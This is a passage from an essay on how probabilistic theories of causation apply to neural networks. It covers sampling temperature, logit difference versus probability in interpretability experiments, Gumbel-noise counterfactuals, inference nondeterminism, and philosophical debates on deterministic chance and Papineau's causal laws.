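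*Adaptive Synaptic Failure Enables Sampling from Posterior Predictive Distributions in the Brain* (McKee, Crandell et al., 2022) distinguishes two sources of uncertainty in a model's predictions: imprecise knowledge of its parameters, and variation that would remain even if the parameters were known. Only the first applies to a forward pass on a fixed input. If the weight distribution is a posterior, the whole 0.24 comes from not knowing the weights.

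It should therefore shrink as data accumulate. In simple statistical models, four times as much data halves the standard deviation, which would reduce a's effect from 0.24 to 0.08, and with unlimited data the effect would disappear. A measure of ignorance should behave like this, but it would be strange if a unit stopped causing an output because someone had collected more evidence about its weight.

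Retraining frequencies, by contrast, don't change when a researcher learns more about one network. If 80% of training runs produce a network in which a certain kind of unit drives an output, that is a fact about the training procedure, and it matters to a developer who plans to train the model again. It doesn't determine what happened inside the network the developer already has.

The probabilities can describe the system itself if it draws new weights for each prediction. *Make Sure You're Unsure* (Berrada, Dathathri and colleagues, 2021) defines networks of this kind, in which each layer's output is random even when its input is fixed. If the example network ran this way, with the weight distributions given above, 0.24 would describe its behavior on (1,1), and even c would make a real but tiny difference to the output.

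## Probabilities from running the system: sampled tokens and floating-point variation

Few networks draw new weights for every prediction, but most language models use randomness when they run. The model scores every possible next token, and the software picks one at random, favoring tokens with higher scores. This randomness is already in the deployed system, so an investigator doesn't have to add it. Deployed systems also vary in a second, much smaller way, because computers round their sums and don't always add the numbers in the same order.

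### From logits to a sampled token

A language model's forward pass ends with one logit for each token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

P(token i) = exp(lᵢ / τ) / Σ exp(lⱼ / τ),

where lᵢ is the logit of token i and the sum runs over all tokens. The temperature, τ, is a setting chosen by whoever runs the model. A high temperature makes the probabilities more equal, and a low one concentrates them on the top-scoring token. The computer then generates a pseudo-random number and uses it to pick a token according to these probabilities. (The number comes from a deterministic algorithm, so it is debatable whether the draw involves real chance.) As τ approaches zero, the procedure turns into greedy decoding, which always takes the token with the highest logit.

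Sampling happens after the network has computed the token probabilities. The input and weights still fix every hidden unit, logit and probability, and only the choice of token is random. Sampling therefore doesn't solve the problems with the conditioning tests. P(Y = 1 | a = 0) is still undefined on a fixed input, and when the input varies, it still screens off every hidden unit from Y.

Interventions, however, now give intermediate probabilities. If we treat z as the logit of Y = 1 in the example network and give Y = 0 a logit of zero, softmax becomes

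P(Y = 1) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z/τ)).

The table shows the results on the input (1,1) at a temperature of 1.

| Unit set to 0 | z | P(Y = 1) | Effect of the unit's presence |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2.5 | 0.924 | – |
| a or b | 0.5 | 0.622 | +0.30 |
| c | 2.5 | 0.924 | 0 |
| d | 3.5 | 0.971 | −0.05 |

The ordinary counterfactual test found no cause on this input. With sampling, the probability-raising test finds that a and b promote the output, d opposes it and c has no effect, which matches how the network works. This required a replacement value (here zero), but no dataset, noise level or dropout rate.

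The test is also permissive. A feature passes if it raises the logit of one option relative to the others, even if the top option is far from changing. Almost every unit in a large model probably moves the logits a little, so almost every unit would count as a positive or negative cause of almost any token. Researchers therefore need a cutoff for effect size, and the size of an effect depends on the temperature.

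| Temperature | Effect of a on (1,1) | Effect of d on (1,1) | Effect of a on (1,0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.22 | −0.07 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.30 | −0.05 | 0.44 |
| 0.5 | 0.26 | −0.01 | 0.68 |
| 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.88 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.99 |
| 0 (greedy) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

As the temperature approaches zero, a's effect on (1,1) falls to 0 and its effect on (1,0) rises to 1. Under greedy decoding, a feature counts as a cause only if changing it changes the top option, so the test is again the counterfactual test.

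Other sampling settings also affect the results. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total probability exceeds p, then rescales their probabilities. With p = 0.9 and a temperature of 1, the intact network on (1,1) always outputs 1, because that output's probability of 0.924 already exceeds p. Removing a makes the other output possible again, so a's effect grows to 0.38. Removing d doesn't change the output probabilities, so d is no longer a negative cause.

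Many experiments, including Meng and colleagues' causal tracing, use softmax probabilities without sampling any tokens. Unless the researcher rescales the logits, these are the probabilities for sampling at a temperature of 1, but the deployed model may sample at 0.7 or use greedy decoding.

### Probability or logit difference?

Researchers also disagree about whether to measure probabilities at all. Zhang and Nanda compared three measures of a model's output: the probability of the right answer, the logit difference, and the KL divergence from the undamaged model's output. The logit difference is the right answer's logit minus that of a chosen wrong answer, rescaled so that 1 means full recovery from the damage.

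In the task of naming the right person, GPT-2 small has two "negative name mover" heads, 10.7 and 11.10, which make the right name less likely. With token replacement, logit difference and KL divergence detected both heads, but probability missed 11.10. Replacement had already cut the right name's average probability to 0.03, so restoring a head could lower it by at most 0.03. Zhang and Nanda's usual cutoff for negative effects came to −0.027, but head 11.10 scored only −0.022. With noise, the right name kept a probability of 0.13, so restoring a harmful head could lower it by more, and probability detected both heads.

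They confirmed the explanation by replacing all the names in the prompt with unrelated ones, which cut the probability of the original answer to about 0.0005. With this change, they detected neither negative head using probability but still detected both using logit difference.

Unit d shows why this happens. It always subtracts 1 from the logit, which lowers the probability of Y = 1 by 0.24 when the logit goes from 0.5 to −0.5, but by less than 0.002 when it goes from −6 to −7.

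The choice of measure also affects where facts appear to be stored. For factual recall in GPT-2 XL, Zhang and Nanda added up the effects of restoring MLPs at the subject's last token and divided the total by the effects at the subject's middle tokens.

| Corruption | Ratio, by probability | Ratio, by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Token replacement | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Gaussian noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

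Meng and colleagues concluded that the last subject token is the important position. But when effects are measured by logit difference, that token has only a slightly larger effect than the others under token replacement, and a smaller effect than the middle tokens under noise.

Zhang and Nanda recommend logit difference and generally advise against probability. They say probability can miss harmful components and can also pick up components that are irrelevant to the task. A head that raised the logits of all names equally would make "Mary" more probable without helping the model choose between Mary and John, and the logit difference would stay the same.

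This is good advice for finding circuits, but someone testing a theory of causation should be more careful. Head 11.10 does lower the probability of the right name, so it passes the test for a negative cause, and only the cutoff excludes it. The two measures also concern different effects. At a temperature of 1, the logit difference is the logarithm of P(Mary)/P(John). A component that increases it makes "Mary" more probable given that the output is one of those two names, but may make "Mary" less probable overall. Suppose "Mary", "John" and a third option have equal logits, and so probabilities of 1/3 each. A component that adds 1 to the logit of "Mary" and 3 to that of the third option increases the logit difference between "Mary" and "John", but lowers the probability of "Mary" to 0.11. Whether the component counts as a positive or negative cause depends on whether the effect is "Mary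 rather than John" or simply "Mary".

### Holding the draw fixed

So far, the effect of a on (1,1) is a difference between two probabilities. We can't tell from this whether a made the difference in a particular run that output 1. For that, we need to know what the same random draw would have produced without a.

In 2024, two groups used the Gumbel-max trick to work out what a language model would have output if the network were changed but the sampling randomness stayed the same. The trick adds independent random noise from the Gumbel distribution to each logit and picks the token with the highest total. Each token is then chosen with exactly its softmax probability. Because all the randomness is in the noise and the rest of the calculation is deterministic, one can change the network, keep the noise, and recompute the output.

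With two options, only the difference L between the two noise values matters, and Y is 1 when z + L is above zero. The table groups the runs on (1,1) at temperature 1 by their value of L.

| L | Share of runs | Y with a | Y without a |
|---|---|---|---|
| above −0.5 | 62.2% | 1 | 1 |
| from −2.5 to −0.5 | 30.2% | 1 | 0 |
| below −2.5 | 7.6% | 0 | 0 |

In this model, the effect of 0.30 is the share of runs in which Y would have been 0 without a. In any single run, Y either would or would not have been 0 without a, just as in a network without sampling. Overdetermination is also a problem again, because in 44% of runs Y stays at 1 if either a or b is removed alone but changes if both are removed.

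Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, made the draw repeatable by storing the state of the random number generator at each token. Restarting from the original seed isn't enough, because the edited input and the original differ in length. They had Llama 3 8B-Instruct write a story about a Captain Lyra, renamed her Maeve in the first sentence, and regenerated the rest with the same noise. The new story began identically but ended differently, so changing the name was enough to change later tokens. Across 4,000 edited outputs from two models, text regenerated with the stored noise was closer to the original than text regenerated with fresh noise.

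Reusing a stored draw can reveal effects that don't show up in group averages. In fictional census records that Llama generated, men and women had the same median income. When Chatzi and colleagues switched a person's sex and reused the noise, most men's incomes stayed the same or fell, and most women's stayed the same or rose.

Often nobody has stored the noise, but *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, by Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), shows how to infer it from the text. At each position, the method draws a total score for the token that appeared, draws lower totals for all the others, and subtracts the logits from these totals. This gives a set of noise values that could have produced the text. If we know only that Y was 1 in a run on (1,1), then L was above −2.5, and the probability that a made the difference is 0.302/0.924, or 0.33.

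Ravfogel and colleagues used this to look for side effects of editing a model. They applied an edit to GPT-2 XL that moves the Louvre from Paris to Rome, then regenerated sentences that began with the first five words of random Wikipedia sentences. An ideal edit would not change these sentences, but on average they changed by roughly 10–15%. For 75 sentences that had placed the Louvre in Paris, the edited model moved it to Rome in only 54.6%. That may understate how well the edit worked, because the noise inferred from each sentence had favoured "Paris".

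*Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) points out that reusing Gumbel noise always increases the counterfactual probability of the token that was observed. When a is removed from the example network, Y = 1 has probability 0.62 with fresh noise, but 0.67 if Y was originally 1 and the noise is reused. *Gumbel Machine* (2026), which generates alternative versions of student writing, uses this bias towards the original output deliberately, adjusting the recovered noise to control how closely new text resembles the original.

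The figure of 0.33 also depends on assuming that the sampler adds Gumbel noise. Many samplers produce the same softmax probabilities but can differ in what the same draw would have produced in an altered network. For the runs on (1,1) that output 1, the probability that a made the difference could be from 0.33 to 0.41, depending on the sampler.

With more than two options, an intervention can make an option more probable and yet stop it from being selected. A common sampling method lays the options end to end along a line from 0 to 1, each with a length equal to its probability, and picks a random point. Suppose A, B and C have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the point is 0.75, which selects B. If an intervention changes the probabilities to 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, the same point selects C, even though B's probability has risen by a larger proportion than C's.

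Gumbel noise rules this out. It satisfies a condition called counterfactual stability, under which the output can switch to another token only if that token's probability rose relative to the original token's. Chatzi and colleagues find this condition appealing but cite Haugh and Singal's argument that its suitability depends on the application. They also note that top-p sampling can break it. Ravfogel and colleagues defend Gumbel noise partly on the grounds that psychologists have long modelled choices as scores plus noise.

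A deployed system uses one particular sampling algorithm, so the choice of algorithm for a counterfactual needn't be a matter of taste. Anyone who has the code and the stored random state can rerun the system with a unit removed. Joshi and colleagues' doubts about counterfactual claims for a single prompt are weaker here, because engineers can record the unobserved factor. If the software didn't use Gumbel sampling, a Gumbel counterfactual describes an imaginary sampler with the same probabilities.

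### When a sampled token becomes part of the input

A language model adds each sampled token to its input and runs again, so each sampled token can influence all later ones. Suppose the example network runs on (1,1), then runs again with its first output as x1 and x2 = 0. At a temperature of 1, the second output is 1 with probability 0.82 if the first was 1, and with probability 0.38 if the first was 0. Unit a in the first run raises the probability that the first output is 1 by 0.30, so it raises the probability that the second output is 1 by 0.30 × 0.44, or about 0.13.

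When the first output is sampled, the original input no longer determines it, so learning that output adds information about the second even when the input is known. The input therefore doesn't screen off the first output from the second, and by Reichenbach's definition the first can be a cause of the second. The input still determines all the hidden units of the first run, so it still screens them off.

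This makes repeated sampling a natural way to study models that write out their reasoning before answering. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) studied a 14-billion-weight reasoning model on ten difficult mathematics problems. For each sentence in a chain of reasoning, they generated 100 continuations that kept the sentence and 100 that restarted just before it. From the second group, they used only continuations whose replacement sentence had a different meaning. They measured the original sentence's importance as the KL divergence between the two groups' distributions of final answers.

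This is close to how Urbaniak and colleagues recommended choosing an alternative value. Their recommendation works for a sampled sentence but not for hidden units, because there is no other value to draw for them.

Sampling whole continuations also captures effects that a sentence has through the tokens sampled after it. One problem asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model was heading for the wrong answer, 20, until its thirteenth sentence proposed converting the number to decimal, which led it to 19. Resampling showed a large rise in accuracy at that sentence. Forcing the model to answer immediately, as some earlier studies did, did not show the rise, because the sentence helped only through the calculations that came after it.

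KL divergence has no sign, so a high importance means that a sentence changed the answers but doesn't indicate which answer it favoured. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) used a signed measure when a model had to say whether to interview a job applicant. They subtracted the probability of "yes" just before a sentence from the probability just after it. This is Suppes's comparison of P(E | C) with P(E), with the preceding text held fixed.

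Bogdan and colleagues also found that a model often repeats a deleted idea a few sentences later, much as later layers can compensate for a missing layer. To measure the effect of an idea's complete absence, they kept resampling until it no longer reappeared. Sentences that set out a plan were hard to eliminate this way, but eliminating them had large effects. A model may still reach the same answer by several independent routes, and they acknowledge that their analysis doesn't fully deal with such overdetermination.

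### Identical prompts, different sums

Commercial language models often answer the same prompt differently even at a temperature of zero, where greedy decoding should remove all of this randomness. The underlying reason is that computers round most numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can affect the total. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) gives two examples. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, while doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. Adding the same eight numbers in different orders produced 102 different totals.

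Rounding alone does not explain why the order of additions would vary between runs. The operations in a language model's typical forward pass add their numbers in a fixed order, and repeating the same large matrix multiplication 1,000 times gave exactly the same result every time. The AI company Thinking Machines Lab therefore argues that a popular explanation, that a graphics processor does many additions at once and combines them in whatever order they finish, is mostly wrong for language models.

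The main cause is variation in batch size, the number of requests a server processes together. With a large batch, each processor core can do a whole sum by itself. With a small one, some cores would otherwise be idle, so the software may split a single sum among several cores and then combine the parts, which changes the order of addition. A server that receives exactly the same set of requests gives exactly the same outputs, but a user can't control what other people send, so the user's outputs can vary with how busy the server is.

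The measured variation can be large. Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026) cites a result in which 1,000 identical runs produced 80 different outputs. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that greedy decoding did not reliably give the same outputs across 12 configurations, which varied in batch size and in the type and number of graphics processors. Storing numbers with 32 bits reduced the variation in the top token's probability to almost zero.

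For a causal test on a single forward pass, rounding matters only when two options nearly tie. The example network is unaffected by rounding because a computer can store all its numbers exactly. Suppose we change its bias from −0.5 to −0.999, and rounding shifts the logit by a random amount between −0.002 and 0.002. On (1,1), the intact network has a logit of 2.001 and always outputs 1. Without a, the logit is 0.001, and the output is 1 in three runs out of four. Unit a therefore raises the probability of Y = 1 by 0.25 under greedy decoding, whereas it would have no effect in exact arithmetic. With the original bias, removing a would leave a logit of 0.5, which is far too large for such errors to change the output.

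When the system samples its output, a rounding error of 0.002 in z changes the probability of Y = 1 by at most 0.0005 at a temperature of 1. If we hold the random draw fixed, rounding can still flip the output, but only when the two totals of logit plus noise are nearly equal.

Near ties are rare at any one token, but a long answer is likely to contain one. If each token has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being changed by rounding, a 1,000-token answer has about a 63% chance of containing at least one change. The changed token becomes part of the model's input, so the rest of the text can change too. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) gives an example in which rounding switches a greedy choice from "eggs" to "butter".

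This is a practical problem for counterfactual tests run on a shared server. If a researcher sets the idle unit c to 0, reruns the prompt when the server is busier, and gets a different answer, they could easily conclude that c caused the original answer. Rerunning the unmodified network several times would show how often its output changes without any intervention.

Engineers can also remove the variation at its source by using batch-invariant kernels, low-level programs that do a network's arithmetic and add the numbers for each request in the same order whatever the batch size. Only matrix multiplication, attention and a normalisation step need rewriting. Willison (2025) notes that Thinking Machines Lab's released code runs Qwen3-8B deterministically on vLLM, a popular program for serving language models. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training*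 (2025) describes adding the same approach to SGLang, another serving program.

According to a summary of *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* on OpenAI's community forum, a task that normally took 26 seconds took 42 with the new kernels, and repeated runs all produced the same completion. Results may still differ across hardware or software versions. But on a single unchanged machine with greedy decoding, the same prompt now always produces the same output, so P(Y = 1 | do(a = 0)) is again either 0 or 1.

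## Which of these probabilities the theories of causation would accept

The probabilities of sampled tokens come from how a deployed system runs, whereas a posterior over weights describes someone's uncertainty about the system. Whether a probability-raising theory can use either depends on what its author means by "probability". Hitchcock reports in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that most proponents mean frequencies (how often something happens in a population) or propensities (how strongly a physical set-up tends to produce an outcome). Suppes instead takes the probabilities from a scientific model, and Skyrms takes them from the beliefs of a rational agent. So some probability-raising theories don't need the single-case chances that Lewis's theory uses.

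### Frequencies, models and beliefs

The table matches each source of probability to the reading that suits it best.

| Source | Reading | What the probability describes |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs from a dataset | Frequency | That set of inputs |
| Noise, random replacement values, masks | Frequency or propensity | The experiment, unless the system also runs this way in use |
| Equal weights on all internal states | Model | An assumption about states, many of which never occur |
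| Posterior over weights | Belief | Someone who knows the training data but not the trained weights |
| Training seeds | Frequency or propensity | The training procedure |
| Sampled tokens | Frequency or propensity | The deployed system, after the forward pass |
| Rounding | Frequency | One server and its traffic |

Frequencies are the safest choice for anyone who wants objective probabilities. Emery, in *Chance and Determinism*, counts a probability as objective only if the world determines it independently of anyone's beliefs or evidence. Frequencies in a dataset meet this standard. The standard excludes even a perfectly rational person's beliefs, since they depend partly on that person's evidence, so it also excludes a posterior over weights.

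Emery argues that in a deterministic system, how often the system starts in each state can explain how often it ends in each state. This is a reply to the common complaint that frequencies explain nothing, because a frequency can't explain itself. The example network outputs 1 on three-quarters of fair inputs because at least one of x1 and x2 is 1 on three-quarters of them. The input and output frequencies are separate facts, so one can explain the other.

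Suppes's reading accepts probabilities from almost any source, since a scientist can write any distribution into a model. It would even accept the equal weights used by Albantakis and colleagues. They don't intend those weights as a prediction, so no observation could favour the weights over any others.

On Skyrms's reading, the result depends on how much the agent knows. An agent who has read the weights and the input is certain of the output, so no unit can raise the output's probability. Researchers who study a network's internals can usually look up both.

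None of these readings assigns a probability between 0 and 1 to an event within a single forward pass on a known input. That would require a deterministic system to have chances between 0 and 1, and philosophers disagree about whether any does.

### The dispute over deterministic chance

Lewis thought determinism was incompatible with chances between 0 and 1. *Deterministic Chance* (Glynn 2010) defends the opposite view, mainly against a 2007 argument by Jonathan Schaffer. Schaffer held that a number must meet certain requirements to count as a chance, and that under determinism only 0 and 1 can meet them. If you know an event's chance, you should normally expect the event to that degree, but if you know the whole past and the deterministic laws, you should be certain whether it will happen. An event with a nonzero chance must also be possible given the past and the laws, and determinism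 allows only one future. Finally, the laws and the past must entail the chance, and Schaffer thought that deterministic laws entail only chances of 0 and 1.

Glynn replies that not all laws are fundamental. Suppose someone crosses two pea plants that each carry a dominant and a recessive version of the genes for pea shape and colour. Mendel's laws give each offspring a 3/16 chance of having round, green peas. Experiments confirm these laws, and people use them to predict and explain, even if deterministic laws governing the plants' particles already fix the result. According to Glynn, the event then has a chance of 3/16 at the level of genetics and a chance of 0 or 1 at the level of particles. He thinks this is no more contradictory than an event having different chances at different times. He argues that Schaffer's requirements all hold if one applies each of them using only the laws of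 one level.

Glynn also argues from causation. He takes it as close to a platitude that causes tend to raise the chances of their effects, which he expresses as a comparison between two conditional chances. If every chance in a deterministic world is 0 or 1, one of the two is always undefined, so no cause there raises the chance of its effect. Glynn concludes that there must be chances between 0 and 1. Lewis instead took the same problem as a reason to avoid conditional probabilities, which seems safer because a theory of causation can do without them. Glynn admits that his version of the platitude is contentious, and his main case doesn't depend on it.

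List and Pivato (2015), in *Emergent Chance*, show how chance could appear when a deterministic system is described coarsely. Their example has a state s between 0 and 1. At each step, s becomes 2s if it is at most ½, and 2 − 2s otherwise. The coarse description records only whether s is in the lower half (A) or the upper half (B). Every sequence of As and Bs is possible, so the letters so far never determine the next one. List and Pivato give each letter a chance of ½.

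They also propose that a probability expresses only ignorance if it becomes 0 or 1 once someone knows the whole history at the chosen level of description. If a gambler has already thrown two dice behind a screen, your probability of 1/36 for a pair of ones expresses only ignorance. Before the throw, at a level that leaves out the exact motion of the dice, the same probability can be a chance.

Emery points out that both sides can link chance to possibility. Opponents of deterministic chance ask what could happen given the exact past, while defenders can ask what could happen given only the large-scale past, such as the earlier temperature and pressure of a gas. She thinks explanation provides a better argument for deterministic chance. Physicists explain why a gas never gathers in one corner of its box by saying that this is extremely improbable, and a probability that only measured someone's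 ignorance could not explain how a gas behaves. Opponents reply that the gas's exact starting state explains its behaviour without any probabilities.

Eagle (2019), in *Chance, Determinism, and Unsettledness*, considers the dispute about possibility a stalemate and argues instead from the idea that an event isn't yet settled if it could still go either way by chance. In a deterministic world the past and the laws settle everything, so no event has a chance between 0 and 1. A higher-level description doesn't seem to allow such chances either, because describing a settled matter less precisely doesn't unsettle it.

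The best reply Eagle finds for defenders is that the past alone may not settle what the laws of nature are, because on some theories they depend on everything that ever happens, including future events. This reply doesn't help much with a forward pass. The computer is subject to the laws of nature, but arithmetic relates the network's output to its input, and no future event can change the value of 2a + 2b − d − 0.5.

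### A coarse description of the example network

Suppose we describe each run of the example network using only a and Y. If a is 1, Y is 1. If a is 0, Y can be 0 or 1, because b can be either. At this level the network is indeterministic, and a = 1 seems to raise the chance of Y = 1. That chance also passes List and Pivato's test, since this description includes no further history that could make the chance 0 or 1.

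However, the description doesn't determine the chance when a = 0. That chance equals the share of inputs with x1 = 0 that also have x2 = 1, so it is ½ for fair, independent inputs but changes with the dataset. Glynn recognises the same gap in physics, where the laws governing particles don't determine how probable each detailed state is, given a large-scale one, so he adds a separate rule to supply those probabilities. List and Pivato acknowledge in a footnote that their A/B example allows many other assignments of chance, but call theirs the most natural because it treats the two letters alike.

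In the A/B example, the distribution over starting states matters little. Suppose states near 1 are more common than states near 0, with a density of 2s. The first letter is then A with probability ¼, but every later letter is A with probability ½, because a single step spreads the states out evenly. Emery describes something similar for a fair coin, where any ordinary range of starting conditions contains about as many that lead to heads as to tails. Nothing in the example network evens out the inputs, so the chance of Y = 1 when a = 0 changes exactly as the frequency of x2 = 1 does.

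The pseudo-random generator that picks tokens is more like the coin. Its internal state determines every draw, but almost any unsystematic way of choosing its starting state should produce nearly the same frequencies. If deterministic systems have chances at all, sampled tokens are much better candidates for having them than hidden units are.

Coarse descriptions also don't distinguish a from its idle copy, since a description that mentions only c and Y gives exactly the same numbers.

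Glynn's own idea of a level is stricter and would probably rule out both descriptions. He expects the properties at a level to explain one another without much help from outside it. When a = 0 and Y = 1, the explanation is that b was on, so a description that omits b leaves out part of the level. Including b and d makes every chance 0 or 1 again.

### Papineau's case against probabilistic theories

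Papineau once defended a probabilistic theory of causation. In *Causal inference and the metaphysics of causation* (2025), he argues that causation doesn't consist in relations between probabilities, even though scientists can often infer causes from those relations.

For example, if anxiety and body weight are uncorrelated but each is correlated with blood pressure, and the study hasn't left out any common causes, then anxiety and weight both affect blood pressure. This inference assumes both that correlated quantities are causally linked, meaning that one causes the other or they share a cause, and that uncorrelated quantities are not. If causal structure is nothing more than a pattern of correlations, as a probabilistic theory implies, both assumptions must be necessary truths.

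Papineau gives exceptions to both. Sea levels in Venice and bread prices in London have both risen since 1800, so they are correlated, but they are not causally linked. Among people with the same blood pressure, those who weigh less are more likely to be anxious. Certain quantum measurements also have correlations that no common cause can screen off. Papineau allows that a defender might be able to exclude these as the wrong sort of correlation.

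Papineau considers cancelling effects a more serious problem. Birth control pills can promote blood clots directly, but they also prevent pregnancy, which itself promotes clots. If the two effects cancelled exactly, the pills would influence clotting without being correlated with it. Such an exact balance is unlikely, but it would be impossible if causation were just correlation. He also cites Pearl's example of a bell that rings when two fair coins match. Neither coin is correlated with the ringing, though both help to cause it. The exclusive-or network works the same way with the output reversed.

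Theories that compare background contexts can handle the bell example, because each coin makes a difference when the other coin's result is held fixed. Eells would call each coin a mixed cause. But these theories still face the problem with the pills. Taking the pills affects whether a woman becomes pregnant, so a background context must leave pregnancy out, and the pills' two effects could still cancel in every context.

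Papineau also objects that general causal claims don't settle what caused a single case. Smoking causes lung cancer, but a particular smoker's cancer may have come from asbestos. He concludes that causation must have more structure than correlations can show.

### Laws with independent noise

He proposes to find that structure in sets of equations. For weight W, anxiety A and blood pressure H, they might be

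W = e_W

A = e_A

H = kW + mA + e_H.

k and m are constants. The e terms are exogenous and stand for all the other influences, in enough microscopic detail to make the equations deterministic. The equations alone don't show which quantities are causes, since anyone can rearrange the last one to give W in terms of H. But if the three e terms are probabilistically independent, the new terms after the rearrangement are not, because the leftover term for W contains e_A and e_H, which also help to determine H.

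Papineau holds that X causes Y if and only if X is an ancestor of Y in an ordered set of deterministic laws whose e terms are all independent. An ancestor of Y is a quantity that affects Y in these laws, directly or through other quantities. Papineau attributes the independence to random microscopic influences on large-scale events in an earlier paper, *The Statistical Nature of Causation* (2022).

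Probabilities thus determine the direction of the laws, but a cause doesn't have to raise the probability of its effect. Two quantities that share no ancestors depend on separate e terms and so can't be correlated, which explains why correlation is usually good evidence of a causal link. The pills are no longer a problem, because laws can contain effects that happen to cancel. Papineau admits that people can contrive equations that have independent terms but run against the real causal order. He thinks further requirements would exclude them, such as requiring the equations to be genuine laws.

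### Hidden units have no noise of their own

In the example network, each input can have its own e term, with x1 = e1 and x2 = e2. These terms are independent if the inputs are independent, which is not the case in a dataset where x1 varies and x2 always equals x1 or always differs from it. The hidden units have no e terms, because x1 and x2 determine their values.

Without such terms, we can't use independence to distinguish a from c. We can write a = x1 and c = x1, and calculate Y from a, b and d. We can also write c = x1 and a = c, and calculate Y from c, b and d, with a weight of 2 on c. Both sets of equations fit every run and have the same independent e terms, but in the second set the idle copy c is an ancestor of Y and a isn't.

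Papineau could reject the second set as not lawlike, because the program that runs the network multiplies a, not c, by 2. That gives the right answer, but it relies on knowing the program rather than on the independence of the noise.

He might instead appeal to the physical computer. Memory errors are rare but happen, and on the input (1,0) an error in a would change Y while an error in c wouldn't. The hardware may therefore have the independent disturbances that the arithmetic lacks. Rounding errors are less promising because the batch size affects many units at once, so the errors may not be independent.

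Masks and unit-level noise supply the missing terms directly. If a and c have independent masks that each leave the unit on with probability 0.9, the two units differ in 18% of runs on the input (1,0). Y always matches a, so the equation that calculates Y from c is wrong whenever the two units differ.

### Do the masks reveal the causes or create them?

A mask changes how the network sets a, but not how it calculates Y from a. The outgoing weight of 2 was there before anyone added masks. Papineau sets a condition for randomised trials: randomising the treatment mustn't disrupt the other dependencies. It could disrupt them if, for example, anxiety about being assigned a drug changed how patients responded to it. A forward pass meets this condition, since later layers apply the same function to whatever values they receive. This suggests that masks reveal a dependence that already existed.

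Papineau's thesis suggests the opposite. If causation requires laws with independent e terms, and the hidden units have none, then they aren't causes until somebody adds the masks. Even a mask that turned hidden unit a off once in a billion runs would make that unit a cause of Y. Papineau might accept this, because he already denies that causation could exist in a world containing only two colliding particles.

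It is easier to believe that a drives the output Y with or without the mask. But the mask changes how often the network enters each state, so the resulting probabilities describe the masked network even if the dependence between a and Y is the same with and without the mask.

Papineau also explains how average effects can guide decisions without any chances. Suppose R happens if A occurs together with some other factors K, or if L occurs, and that A is independent of K and L. Then

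P(R | A) − P(R | not-A) = P(K) − P(K and L).

This is the probability that K holds and L doesn't, in which case A makes the difference. For unit a, K always holds and L is the event that b is on, so with independent inputs the formula gives P(x2 = 0), the same average effect as before. An engineer who doesn't yet know the inputs can use this number to decide whether to keep a. The formula assumes that A never prevents R, so it doesn't apply to the exclusive-or network.

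### Doing without probabilities

Once the input is known, a researcher can ask what would have happened without the feature instead of using probabilities. Northcott thinks this is how people normally judge single cases, even when chance is involved. Suppose an unstable atom has a 50% chance of decaying and setting off a bomb, and the bomb explodes. People say that whoever put the atom there caused the explosion, not that they caused it to degree 0.5.

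Northcott says that when people don't know what would otherwise have happened, they make their best guess. Suppose that 5% of people would get lung cancer whether or not they smoked, and another 15% would get it only if they smoked. There is then a one-in-four probability that a smoker with lung cancer would have got it anyway. Researchers rarely have to guess with a neural network, since they can run it again without the feature.

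The drawback is that Northcott's test misses overdetermined causes, such as a and b on (1,1). The 2005 version of Halpern and Pearl's definition handles such cases. Roughly, it counts C as a cause of E if both occurred and other variables can be set to values at which E depends on C. Those settings must not prevent E while C is present. On (1,1), setting b to 0 gives a logit of 0.5 with a on and −1.5 with a off, so a is a cause. By the same reasoning, b is a cause, but c and d are not, since turning either of them off never changes Y from 1 to 0.

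Halpern's later version, to which Urbaniak and colleagues compare their Probabilistic Causal Impact score, holds other variables only at their actual values. Under this version, neither a nor b alone is a cause on (1,1), but the two together are. The table compares the tests when every unit can be only 0 or 1.

| Test | Cause of Y = 1 on (1,1) | Cause of Y = 1 on (1,0) | Cause of Y = 0 on (0,0) |
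|---|---|---|---|
| Northcott | None | a | a and b, separately |
| Halpern and Pearl, 2005 | a and b, separately | a | a and b, separately |
| Halpern's later version | a and b, jointly | a | a and b, separately |

Under the 2005 definition, a has the same status on (1,1) and (1,0), although removing it would have changed the output only on (1,0). The definition also counts more things as causes if units can take intermediate values. On (1,0), setting a to 0.5 gives a logit of 0.5 when d is off and −0.5 when d is on, so d being off then counts as a cause of Y = 1. In a large network with continuous values, some setting of the other units would probably make the output depend on almost any unit with a route to it.

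Halpern's later version is stricter, but it requires searching through sets of units. If ten units are each enough for the output, removing any nine of them does not change the output, so the analyst has to test all ten together. Neither version measures how much each unit matters. Probabilistic Causal Impact does, by averaging over changes to the units, but the analyst again has to choose a distribution for those changes.

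Papineau favours definitions of this general kind for single cases, but notes that the choice of variables can affect the result. If a researcher treats "a or b is on" as one variable, it passes even the simple counterfactual test on (1,1). He also objects that most philosophers who use causal models assume the direction of dependence without explaining it. This objection matters less for a forward pass, because the program specifies which values the computer calculates from which others.

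All three tests apply only to single runs, so a general claim about a still depends on a choice of inputs.
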